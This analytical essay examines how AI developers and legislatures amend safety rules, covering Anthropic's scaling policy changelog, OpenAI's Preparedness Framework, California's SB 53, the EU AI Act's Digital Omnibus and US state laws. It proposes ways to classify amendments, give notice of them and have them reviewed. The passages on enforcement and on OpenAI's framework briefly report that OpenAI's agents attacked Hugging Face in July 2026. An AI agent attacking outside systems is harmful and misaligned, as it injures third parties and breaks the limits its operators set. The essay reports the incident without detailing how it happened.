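The company still labels its changes, and the labels can mislead. On its website, Anthropic described version 3.1 as two minor updates that did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it also described the changes as mostly clarifications, but added that one of them involved "some substantive changes", which someone who read only the website would have missed. Anthropic also called version 2.2 a minor revision, although the revision amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the attackers that the company's security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that those insiders had little bearing on the risks in question, which may be right and is a reason to approve the change,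 but doesn't make it minor.

A company can reduce these disputes by judging amendments by their effects. It could treat an amendment as material if it would have changed a past decision, weakens anyone's obligations, gives outsiders less information, or moves a decision to someone else. The proposer would apply this test in writing, and an independent body could overrule the proposer's conclusion.

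The independent body can check a random sample of minor changes instead of studying every one. Suppose it reads a quarter of them closely. A company that mislabels one change has a 75% chance of escaping notice. If it mislabels four, the chance that all four escape is $0.75^4$, or about 32%.

### Independent review, consultation and consent

Anthropic has rules for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy doesn't require a similar review of amendments, but the company could extend these rules to material ones.

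If an amendment is reviewed, the reviewers should finish before the board votes. Anthropic says it will try to work towards that order for risk reports. The order probably matters even more for amendments, because a board that has just approved a text is reluctant to reopen it.

The policy asks Anthropic to consult the Trust on amendments but does not require the Trust's approval. The Trust has stronger powers elsewhere in the policy. Both the Trust and the board must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the danger relatively small. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval when choosing outside reviewers, though it only has to consult the board.

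This leaves a gap like the one in New Zealand's electoral law. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its power over the choice of reviewers, but the board could remove that power in a later version after consulting the Trust, even if every trustee objected.

Consultation can still have some force because the Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and it might eventually replace some members of a board that kept ignoring it. But this remedy is slow, and a relaxed rule could allow a launch long before any director's seat came up. There is a reasonable case against giving the Trust a veto, since directors are legally responsible for the company and a veto would let a small group block a correction that the company needs quickly.

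A middle course is for the board to publish the Trust's view with each amendment, answer any objection in writing, and wait 30 days before overriding it. Anthropic's changelog doesn't record what the Trust advised on any of the nine versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the Trust has ever objected. The *2026 Public Benefit Report*, which Anthropic plans to repeat every year, closes with a commentary from the trustees, who could use it to list the amendments they opposed.

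OpenAI's wording is less clear. Section 7.1 of its framework is titled "Update and approval process" but doesn't name anyone who approves an update. Material updates go "for oversight" to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company responsible for compliance with the EU Code, and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This could mean that these directors may stop an update, or only that they are told about it. The older Preparedness Framework is clearer because it names who decides and who can reverse the decision. Adding "no material update takes effect until both bodies approve it" would remove the ambiguity.

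### Notice and comment before the change takes effect

Neither company promises to let outsiders comment before a change takes effect. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before its effective date, so it may publish on the same day. It did so with version 3.0, releasing the policy and its reasons on 24 February 2026.

Readers then found two passages that needed clarifying, and Anthropic amended them in version 3.1, which took effect 37 days after version 3.0. If the company had published a draft, readers could have found these passages before version 3.0 took effect.

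Anthropic gives longer notice when it changes its rules for customers than when it changes its safety policy. In October 2026 it published a usage policy that banned, among other things, sustained cruelty towards its models. The policy would take effect five weeks later, on 12 November, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Customers may need time to change their behaviour, whereas the safety policy mainly binds Anthropic. But the public bears some of the risk if Anthropic relaxes a safeguard, so it also has an interest in advance notice.

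One possible reply is that readers already had notice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published on the day of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. Such a general warning gives readers a reason not to rely too heavily on a promise, but it doesn't give them a specific draft to criticise.

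Giving notice of an amendment has drawbacks. At the pace Faisal reports, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about a fifth during a 30-day comment period. A draft can reveal a planned launch to rivals, and attackers can use any explanation of why a safeguard fails to get around it. A public comment period may also attract more replies from competitors and large customers than from anyone else.

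These costs justify exceptions more than they justify giving no notice. A company could tighten a rule at once and take comments afterwards, but wait 30 days before loosening one. It could give sensitive details only to an independent body and an outside reviewer. Anthropic does roughly this with its risk reports. When it removes something from one, it discloses the removal and tries to explain it, and the outside reviewer assesses whether the removal was reasonable. The same approach to amendments would let the public see that a rule was changing even when it couldn't see every detail.

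### Publishing the text, the changes and the old version

Readers need both a redline, which shows every altered word without explaining the changes, and a changelog, which explains only the changes its author chose to mention. By comparing the two, readers can find changes that the company made without giving a reason.

A complete rewrite needs a table that lists each old duty beside its successor, with a blank where the duty has none. Anthropic's changelog covers version 2.0 in eleven paragraphs, each on a different change and most with reasons. Its entry for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, gives no details and links to an essay, where a table would have helped more.

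Anthropic does something close to this for its safety goals. Its page *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of goals the company has completed or meaningfully modified. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The page gives the original deadline of 1 January 2027, the completion date of 6 October 2026 and the comparison Anthropic used to judge success. Readers can check the company's claim against its original promise. If a company overwrites its old page, only people who saved a copy can do that.

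Supporting documents need the same care. Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting breaches in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. For several weeks, outsiders who consulted the published version were reading the old rules.

### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can lawfully end without changes. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, according to the text on CounselStack.

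The statute's 30-day deadline applies to changes that a company makes to the text of its own framework. If a model develops a dangerous ability and the company leaves its framework alone, the deadline never starts. An August 2026 summary in the National Law Review describes the rule as a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which could wrongly suggest that a company has to rewrite its rules within a month whenever its models or risks change.

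The law also allows a gap between making a change and publishing it. Suppose a company relaxes a rule on 1 September, launches a model on 10 September and publishes the new text with its reasons on 30 September. It has met the deadline, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* shows that the company must also comply with its framework, and on launch day the public could read only the old version. The company would argue that the new text was already in force, and a regulator might disagree. A company can remove the doubt by stating in its framework that the published text applies until it publishes a new version.

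The clause requires a company to justify a change, but the justification doesn't have to be good, and no one can veto the change. The clause applies only to the document a company designates as its framework under the law, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the 30-day rule probably doesn't reach its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules on internal use of models. If Calvin is right, the state supervises changes to the weaker document and leaves the company to set the terms for changing the stronger one.

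Known enforcement has concerned what companies did, not how they changed their rules. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Later that month, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

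Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accused it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices he calls risky, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

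None of these cases appears to test the duty to justify a modification, so companies still have to guess what a court would call "material". The lawsuit may still matter for amendments, because Bonta also argues that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive. If a court agrees, a company that gives false reasons for relaxing a rule could face a similar claim.

### Models already in training or in use

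An amendment should specify which models it covers, which depends on what the rule regulates. A company can immediately apply a new limit on who may use a model to all its models, but it would have to retrain a finished model to apply a new rule about training data.

When a rule gets stricter, the simplest choice is to apply the change only to new models. This protects work that the company began in good faith, but it also encourages the company to start training early to avoid the stricter rule. If the rule covers models whose training begins after 1 June, the company can start training on 31 May and sell the result for years. Several training runs that begin just before the date would be a sign of this. Basing the rule on the launch date instead makes it harder to avoid, and older models can have a fixed period to comply.

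The company also has to decide when an updated model counts as new. SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports for "substantially modified" models as well as new ones. A framework could use the same standard, but it would need a way to measure "substantially", such as a gain of a certain size on a named test.

A company might loosen a rule so that it can launch a particular model that failed under it. To prevent this, a model that failed under the old rule could remain subject to that rule unless an independent body agrees to exempt it. If the old test was faulty, the body can confirm this, and the model launches a few weeks late.

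### Finding out whether the change worked

The drafters should choose a review date, a reviewer and a measure of success before the amendment takes effect. Otherwise the people who proposed it can pick whichever result looks best. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a short section on changes to the policy since the previous report, and an assessment of results would fit naturally there.

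The first time a company applies an amended rule to a real case is also a good time for a review. Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research in April 2026 and again in July. On 10 November it disclosed in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest model had not met the threshold.

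Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. The July text allows for this because it covers a doubling of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. This lets the company act before progress has fully accelerated, which is an advantage for a safety rule. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects from models it hasn't released, so reviewers of the July amendment should ask whether Anthropic could publish the forecast behind its decision.

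### A model amendment record

In the record below, the developer with a safety trust lengthens the interval between its tests. This is a tier 2 change, so it needs 30 days' notice and the votes of five directors and three trustees. The developer and all the figures and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposer and date | The safety officer, 1 February 2027 |
| Old text | "The company repeats its tests every three months." |
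| New text | "The company repeats its tests every four months. It also runs a short biology test on every update before release. If the score is at least 5 points above the score in the last full round, it starts a new full round within 7 days." |
| Problem and evidence | Two of last year's 12 updates raised the biology score by at least 5 points. Staff tested them 41 and 63 days after release. |
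| Could the company follow the old rule? | Yes. It finished all four rounds on time last year. |
| Alternatives rejected | Keeping the three-month interval and adding the extra rounds. This would take 12 weeks of work a year, and the team has 10. Hiring more testers would take six months. |
| Effect on past cases | Full rounds on the two updates would have started within 7 days. One update that gained 4 points would have waited up to 30 days longer. |
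| Launches due within 90 days | One, on 10 May. It will have a full round of tests before release under either text. |
| Classification | Material, because the regular interval gets longer. No trustee disputed this. |
| Outside review | An evaluator with no financial interest in the company supported the change but preferred a trigger of 3 points. The officer kept 5, because scores vary by up to 3 points when staff retest an unchanged model. |
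| Notice and comments | The company published a draft on 1 March and received 11 comments by 31 March. The draft compared each update with the one before. A reader pointed out that repeated gains of 4 points would never trigger a round, so the officer changed the comparison to the last full round. |
| Approval | 6 April. Directors voted 7 to 2 and trustees 3 to 2. |
| Dissent | Two trustees objected that a model could gain an ability that the short test can't detect, and that the company would now find it later. |
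| Publication | 6 April, with a redline, this record and a link to the old version |
| Information withheld | The questions in the short test, because publishing them would spoil it. The trustees and the evaluator have read them. |
| Effective date and transition | 20 April. Models already on sale have their next full round on the old date and then move to the new interval. |
| Later review | By 20 April 2028. The trust will choose a reviewer who didn't work on the change. |
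| Measure of success | Staff start a full round within 7 days of every update that meets the trigger. |
| What reverses the change | If a full round finds a model scoring 60 or more that the short test had scored below 60, the three-month interval returns at once. The short test stays in place. |

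## How AI laws are revised after they pass

The hypothetical developer needed eleven weeks and fourteen votes to change one testing interval. Changing a number in an AI law can require the agreement of hundreds of politicians, while companies are already spending money to comply with the old number. Legislatures therefore often keep control of the main text and delegate the power to update details to an executive body.

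### Three routes in the EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Many of the strictest apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and AI used for safety in products regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

| Route | What it can change | Who decides | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
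| Ordinary amendment | Anything in the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Both must approve |
| Delegated act | Named details, such as the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold | The Commission | Parliament or the Council can object |
| Scheduled evaluation | Nothing directly | The Commission reports and may propose an amendment | Fixed dates |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission, the EU's executive, makes under a power that Parliament and the Council have given it. The EU treaties allow delegated acts only for non-essential parts of a law, much as the Vienna Convention excludes policy from its technical annexes.

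Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses within areas that Annex III already covers, such as employment. Adding a new area requires an ordinary amendment. Under Article 6, a system in a listed area can be exempt from high-risk status if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission may add exemptions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that the rules cover harmless systems, and it must remove an exemption if such evidence shows that removal is necessary to maintain protection. The Commission judges the evidence in both cases.

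Article 97 sets the terms on which the Commission holds its powers to adopt delegated acts. The version now in force appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the law that amended the Act in July. Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before they expire, and they renew for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this in time. Either can also revoke a power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain in force.

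When the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of a delegated act, each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either one can stop the act by objecting. But under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, or 361 out of 720. If 340 members vote to object, 200 vote against and the rest stay away, the objection fails. Members who stay away therefore help the act pass, as do governments that don't respond under tacit acceptance in the shipping treaties.

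The Commission must also review the Act on a timetable set out in the European Commission's *Article 112*. Every year it assesses whether to amend the list of high-risk uses (Annex III) and the list of banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether supervision works. It must complete a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that, and a separate assessment of enforcement by August 2031. It is easy to check whether the Commission meets these deadlines, but meeting them does not require anyone to amend the Act.

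The compute threshold has no review date of its own. It would come up in the full evaluation of 2029, five years after the Act came into force. Before then, the Commission must amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, which seems right. But the duty lacks most of what a usable trigger needs, because it sets no date for measuring anything and no consequence if the Commission never decides. Parliament or a member state could in principle ask the Court of Justice to rule that the Commission had failed to act, but would have to show that a change had become necessary.

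### What the non-regression wording forbids

When the Commission changes the exemptions in Article 6 of the EU AI Act, the change "shall not decrease the overall level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". Article 7 sets a similar condition for taking a use off the high-risk list. These non-regression clauses bind only the Commission. Parliament and the Council can still lower protection by ordinary amendment, because a legislature usually can't stop itself from changing its own laws.

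Many products already have their own safety laws, and the July amendment added a paragraph to Article 2 that lets the Commission switch off duties in the AI Act that those laws duplicate. It may do so only if the product law gives at least as much protection as the duty in question and the change does not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which duties it will limit.

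Suppose the AI Act required the maker of a medical device to keep logs for ten years, and the device law required two. Under the older wording, the Commission might have argued that stricter device rules on clinical trials made up for the shorter logs, so that protection "overall" was no lower. The new wording requires a comparison of one duty with its counterpart, and two years of logs are plainly not equivalent to ten. (The figures are invented.)

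Even this version could be disputed, because it requires equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". A human-oversight duty might protect patients from both injury and discrimination. If a device law matched only the protection against injury, a manufacturer could argue that the word "or" makes that sufficient. Blocking the change would then depend on the condition on overall protection, and judges would have to decide what "overall" means.

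Under Article 51, the Commission could raise the compute threshold, and so remove the presumption of systemic risk from some models, without having to show that protection stays the same. It would instead have to show that the new threshold reflects the state of the art.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

Training compute is the number of elementary calculations, called floating-point operations, used to train a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities". It therefore classifies the model as having systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

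The provider has two weeks to notify the AI Office, according to Pinsent Masons. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider may then use evidence of its model's capabilities to argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but must then show that the model does present such a risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has the burden of proof.

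In June 2025 Epoch AI counted over 30 models trained at about this scale. OpenAI's GPT-4, the first of them, had come out only a little over two years earlier. The obvious response is a higher threshold, so it's worth working out how long one would last. If training compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a developer needs

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years to increase its training compute by a factor of $k$. With growth of about fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes $\ln 10 / \ln 5 \approx 1.43$ years, or 17 months. With threefold growth it takes 25 months.

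The biggest developers have already passed $10^{26}$. By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 used several times that amount in February 2025. The 17 months is therefore how long the rest of the field needs to catch up. If every developer's training compute grew fivefold a year, about 30 models would be above $10^{26}$ by November 2026, as many as were above $10^{25}$ in June 2025. Real growth is less even, and some developers now spend their extra compute on letting a finished model reason for longer, which isn't included in training compute. Still, a threshold raised tenfold in mid-2025 would probably be starting to cover many models by now. The period for objections alone takes three to six months, up to a third of the time the new threshold would remain useful.

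The European Commission has not proposed a replacement figure. Its question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), lists two options, changing the number or adding further thresholds. The Commission also promised clearer classification rules that would draw on work by the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. The threshold was still $10^{25}$ when the July 2026 amendment came into force.

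People who want to raise the threshold argue that the Act is meant to pick out the most advanced models, and that a threshold dozens of models have crossed no longer does that. The Commission described the purpose of updates the same way. A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate its staff on the models most likely to be dangerous, and would spare smaller developers the work of rebutting the presumption.

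However, a model doesn't become safer because a rival trains a bigger one. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language ability was falling about threefold a year as developers learned to use compute more efficiently. At that rate, an ability that took $10^{25}$ operations in August 2024 took only about $10^{24}$ two years later. Over those two years, a threshold meant to catch that ability should have fallen by a factor of nine, while one meant to catch the same leading group of models should have risen by a factor of 25, leaving the two more than 200 times apart.

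Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to update the threshold, without specifying whether to raise or lower it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold over time. But it regulates these models because they could cause large-scale harm, and for that purpose keeping the threshold fixed or lowering it makes more sense. The Commission will have to choose between these aims before it can defend any particular threshold.

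Raising the threshold automatically would avoid the need for repeated delegated acts. If it had gone up fivefold each August since 2024, it would have stood at $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ in August 2026. But a model trained with slightly less compute than that would escape the presumption, even though it was probably far more capable than anything on sale when the Act passed. Automatic indexation also assumes that training compute keeps growing at the same rate. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the threshold would soon exceed the compute used to train any existing model.

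Replacing compute with tests of what models can do would address the real concern more directly, and would catch small models that have learned from larger ones or that reason for a long time before answering. But tests stop being informative once most models score near the top, and developers can't know a model's score before training it. They can calculate compute while planning a training run, and outsiders can estimate it from the hardware. Since the Act already allows evidence about capabilities to override the compute threshold in both directions, it seems better to keep compute as a simple first filter and improve the tests used to rebut it.

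Another attractive option is to add a second threshold, with light duties at $10^{25}$ and full duties higher up. The lighter duties would probably need an ordinary amendment, because the power in Article 51 covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, and a different article sets the duties.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI is the first formal set of amendments to the EU AI Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission published it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and it became law on 27 July 2026. Its most important change postponed the main duties for high-risk AI.

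| Systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU explained the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open their amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were behind schedule, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The lawmakers thought that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than it was worth.

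This is a fair reason to wait. A company that has to design a risk-management system without the standard may have to build it twice, and a duty that no authority can enforce protects few people. But governments caused some of the delay themselves, since member states were responsible for setting up those authorities, and their ministers then voted in the Council to postpone the duties.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed the standards were ready, with the new dates in the table as the latest start. Parliament and the Council kept the dates but dropped the condition. A fixed date lets companies plan and doesn't depend on the Commission's judgement of what counts as ready. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

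The Omnibus also eased some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. Small and medium-sized firms can follow simpler rules on quality management, and slightly larger ones can file simpler technical documents. A narrower definition of "safety component" leaves out AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger people. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write consistent protections into the machinery law by August 2028.

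Other changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools built for the purpose and general ones that can foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. Lawmakers added the ban to the Commission's proposal during the negotiations, after "nudification" apps had spread widely, and partly justified it by pointing to the Act's yearly review of banned practices. The AI Office also gained powers to inspect premises, make companies' promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on some AI systems.

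Civil society groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the package as a rollback of protection. They argue that postponement weakens the law even though its aims stay the same. For example, someone rejected by a badly tested hiring system in March 2027 gets none of the protection they would have had under the original timetable. The recitals state that the changes do not reduce the protection the Act seeks to achieve, but this is true of the delay only in the sense that the high-risk duties remain in the text.

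The delay also has a permanent effect because it moved the cut-off for an exemption. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties cover a system already on the market before the start date only if its maker later changes the design significantly. According to the recitals, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements.

Suppose one company launches a hiring tool in October 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. The competitor must meet every high-risk duty. The earlier tool, which the original timetable would have covered, stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. Many software makers will redesign their products within a few years and lose the exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But the 16-month delay still creates a group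 of systems that may never come under the rules, so the critics are right on this point that changing the date changed what the law requires.

Lawmakers postponed duties under the EU AI Act but kept the review dates in Article 112. The full evaluation due in August 2029 would have covered three years of experience with the duties for sensitive uses and two years with those for products. It will now cover 20 months and 12 months, respectively. The first four-yearly report is due on 2 August 2028, the day the duties for products begin. If the Commission finds little evidence of benefit in 2029, that may be only because the duties had not applied for long.

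### How American laws changed

Executive Order 14110 shows how quickly a rule can end when one person controls it. President Biden signed the order in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and sensibly instructed the Commerce Department to update that threshold regularly. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before the department had finished a permanent reporting rule. He needed no vote and gave no notice period, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time.

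California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to define a frontier model, and applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update these definitions. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover its model, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Those are good criteria for any threshold. But the department can only advise, and the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definitions.

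California requires a yearly review of the threshold but gives nobody the power to act on it quickly, while the European Commission has that power but no deadline for a review. A legislature could combine the two by requiring a yearly published assessment and letting an agency adjust the threshold within stated limits, for example by no more than a factor of ten, unless legislators object.

New York changed its RAISE Act before it took effect. The bill passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act follows California's approach of requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It drops the ban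 on release and limits the fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The tenfold cut in fines matters, but it only changed a parameter. The ban on release was closer to a core commitment, since it was the provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Aligning the two states' laws makes compliance simpler for developers and gives companies that operate in both states less reason to challenge either law. But it also means that no one has tried the stricter rule, so there is no evidence about whether it would have worked.

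Colorado's AI Act has changed the most. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to start in February 2026. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Legislators tried and failed to rewrite it in a special session in August 2025, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they appear to have replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts in January 2027. Companies with customers in Colorado should confirm this against the state's current statutes.

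### Public reasons, courts and lobbying

Legislatures leave a better record of their revisions than companies do. Anyone can compare the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus with Parliament's position of 16 June, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated, and with the final law. The recitals give a reason for most changes. Anthropic's changelog doesn't record what the company's trust advised on any amendment.

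The public record of how the EU revises AI laws is incomplete because lawmakers settle most disputed points in closed meetings between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. A negotiating note by the Council of the EU (2026), which the news outlet Table.Media posted online, describes numerous technical meetings in three weeks and an annex with the agreed passages in green. Outsiders can see the results of those meetings but usually have to guess who gave way and why.

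Opponents in a legislature can also change the result, whereas critics of a company's policy can only try to persuade the company. The Commission proposed to stop requiring companies to register systems that they judge exempt from high-risk status, but Parliament and the Council kept the requirement and shortened the form. This preserves a public list of the exemptions companies claim, which anyone looking for abuse will need.

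Courts can also change how AI laws apply. A company can challenge the AI Office's fines before the Court of Justice, and the Court can annul a delegated act that goes beyond the Commission's powers. In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI himself, but he couldn't do the same to state laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws he considered burdensome, so American courts may decide how far states can regulate AI.

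Legislatures are slower than companies to revise their rules. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to law, which is quick for the EU, while Anthropic corrected two unclear passages in its rewritten policy in 37 days. Negotiators had hoped to agree on the Omnibus in late April 2026 but missed that date because they disagreed about the product laws in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The text was published on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk duties were due to start, and Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) called this the very last minute.

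Companies had to decide months earlier whether to prepare for the August deadline. Those that bet on a delay saved money, while those that paid to comply early gained little. Next time, more companies may bet on a delay, and lawmakers may then hear that industry isn't ready. Kydland and Prescott described the same problem, which arises here because companies don't fully believe the legislature's announced plan.

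A long gap between passing a law and applying it also gives its opponents time to lobby. They can point to the costs companies are already estimating, before the people the law would protect have seen any benefit.

| Law | Planned gap before the main duties | What changed before they applied |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 24 to 36 months | Postponed by 12 to 16 months, with some duties lighter |
| Colorado AI Act | About 20 months | Postponed, then apparently replaced |
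| New York RAISE Act | 90 days in the bill as passed | Release ban dropped, fines cut, start moved to 2027 |
| California SB 53 | About 3 months | Nothing |

Four laws are too few to establish a pattern, and the RAISE Act fits this one badly because the governor obtained its changes as a condition of signing. The laws also aren't directly comparable. Demanding laws tend to get both longer preparation periods and stronger opposition, and SB 53 was a milder successor to a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, so much of the lobbying had already happened.

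Short gaps also cause problems, because companies and regulators need time to prepare. A legislature could start with duties that need no new standards, such as registration and incident reporting, and leave technical duties for later. If companies then ask for more time, the incident reports would give lawmakers some evidence about harm. If lawmakers postpone a duty, they can keep the original cut-off date for exemptions, so that a system sold during the delay still has to comply when the duty begins.

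## Revising after an incident: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

A company can respond to evidence of harm much faster than a legislature because it can change what its staff do before it changes its written policies. In 2026, OpenAI restricted its research systems soon after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. It promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework, but had apparently not published a new version by early December. The version in force during the attack came from a planned revision in April 2025.

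### The rules of December 2023

OpenAI adopted the first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It created a Preparedness team to run tests and the Safety Advisory Group to review them, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records. Staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that they had to repeat the tests at least every time effective training compute doubled. (Effective compute also counts gains from better algorithms.)

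Staff rated each model before and after adding safeguards, and the rating after safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with it. OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower in every area, and could develop it further only if it was rated high or lower in every area. For example, OpenAI could keep developing a model that was still rated high for cybersecurity, but couldn't release it until better safeguards lowered that rating.

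### The April 2025 revision

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| What the level describes | Risk left after safeguards | What the model can do |
| Condition for release | Medium or lower | At High or above, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for further development | High or lower | At Critical, safeguards that do the same during development |
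| Persuasion | Covered | Handled under other policies |

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This overstates the change, because the two scales measure different things. The 2023 limit applied to risk after safeguards, so a model whose safeguards reduced its risk from high to medium could already have been released. But the revision did remove a fixed limit. OpenAI had described medium risk in advance, so a reader could ask whether a released model fitted the description. Since 2025, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership have judged case by case whether safeguards are sufficient.

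OpenAI also introduced five criteria for the dangers it would track. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed. It may have been the last, since propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it.

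Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the downgrade, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than weapons or cyberattacks. Those are good reasons to rely more on monitoring after release. But a usage policy takes effect once a model is on sale, so persuasion no longer had a threshold that could stop a release.

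Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering a risk's priority just as their models approached it.

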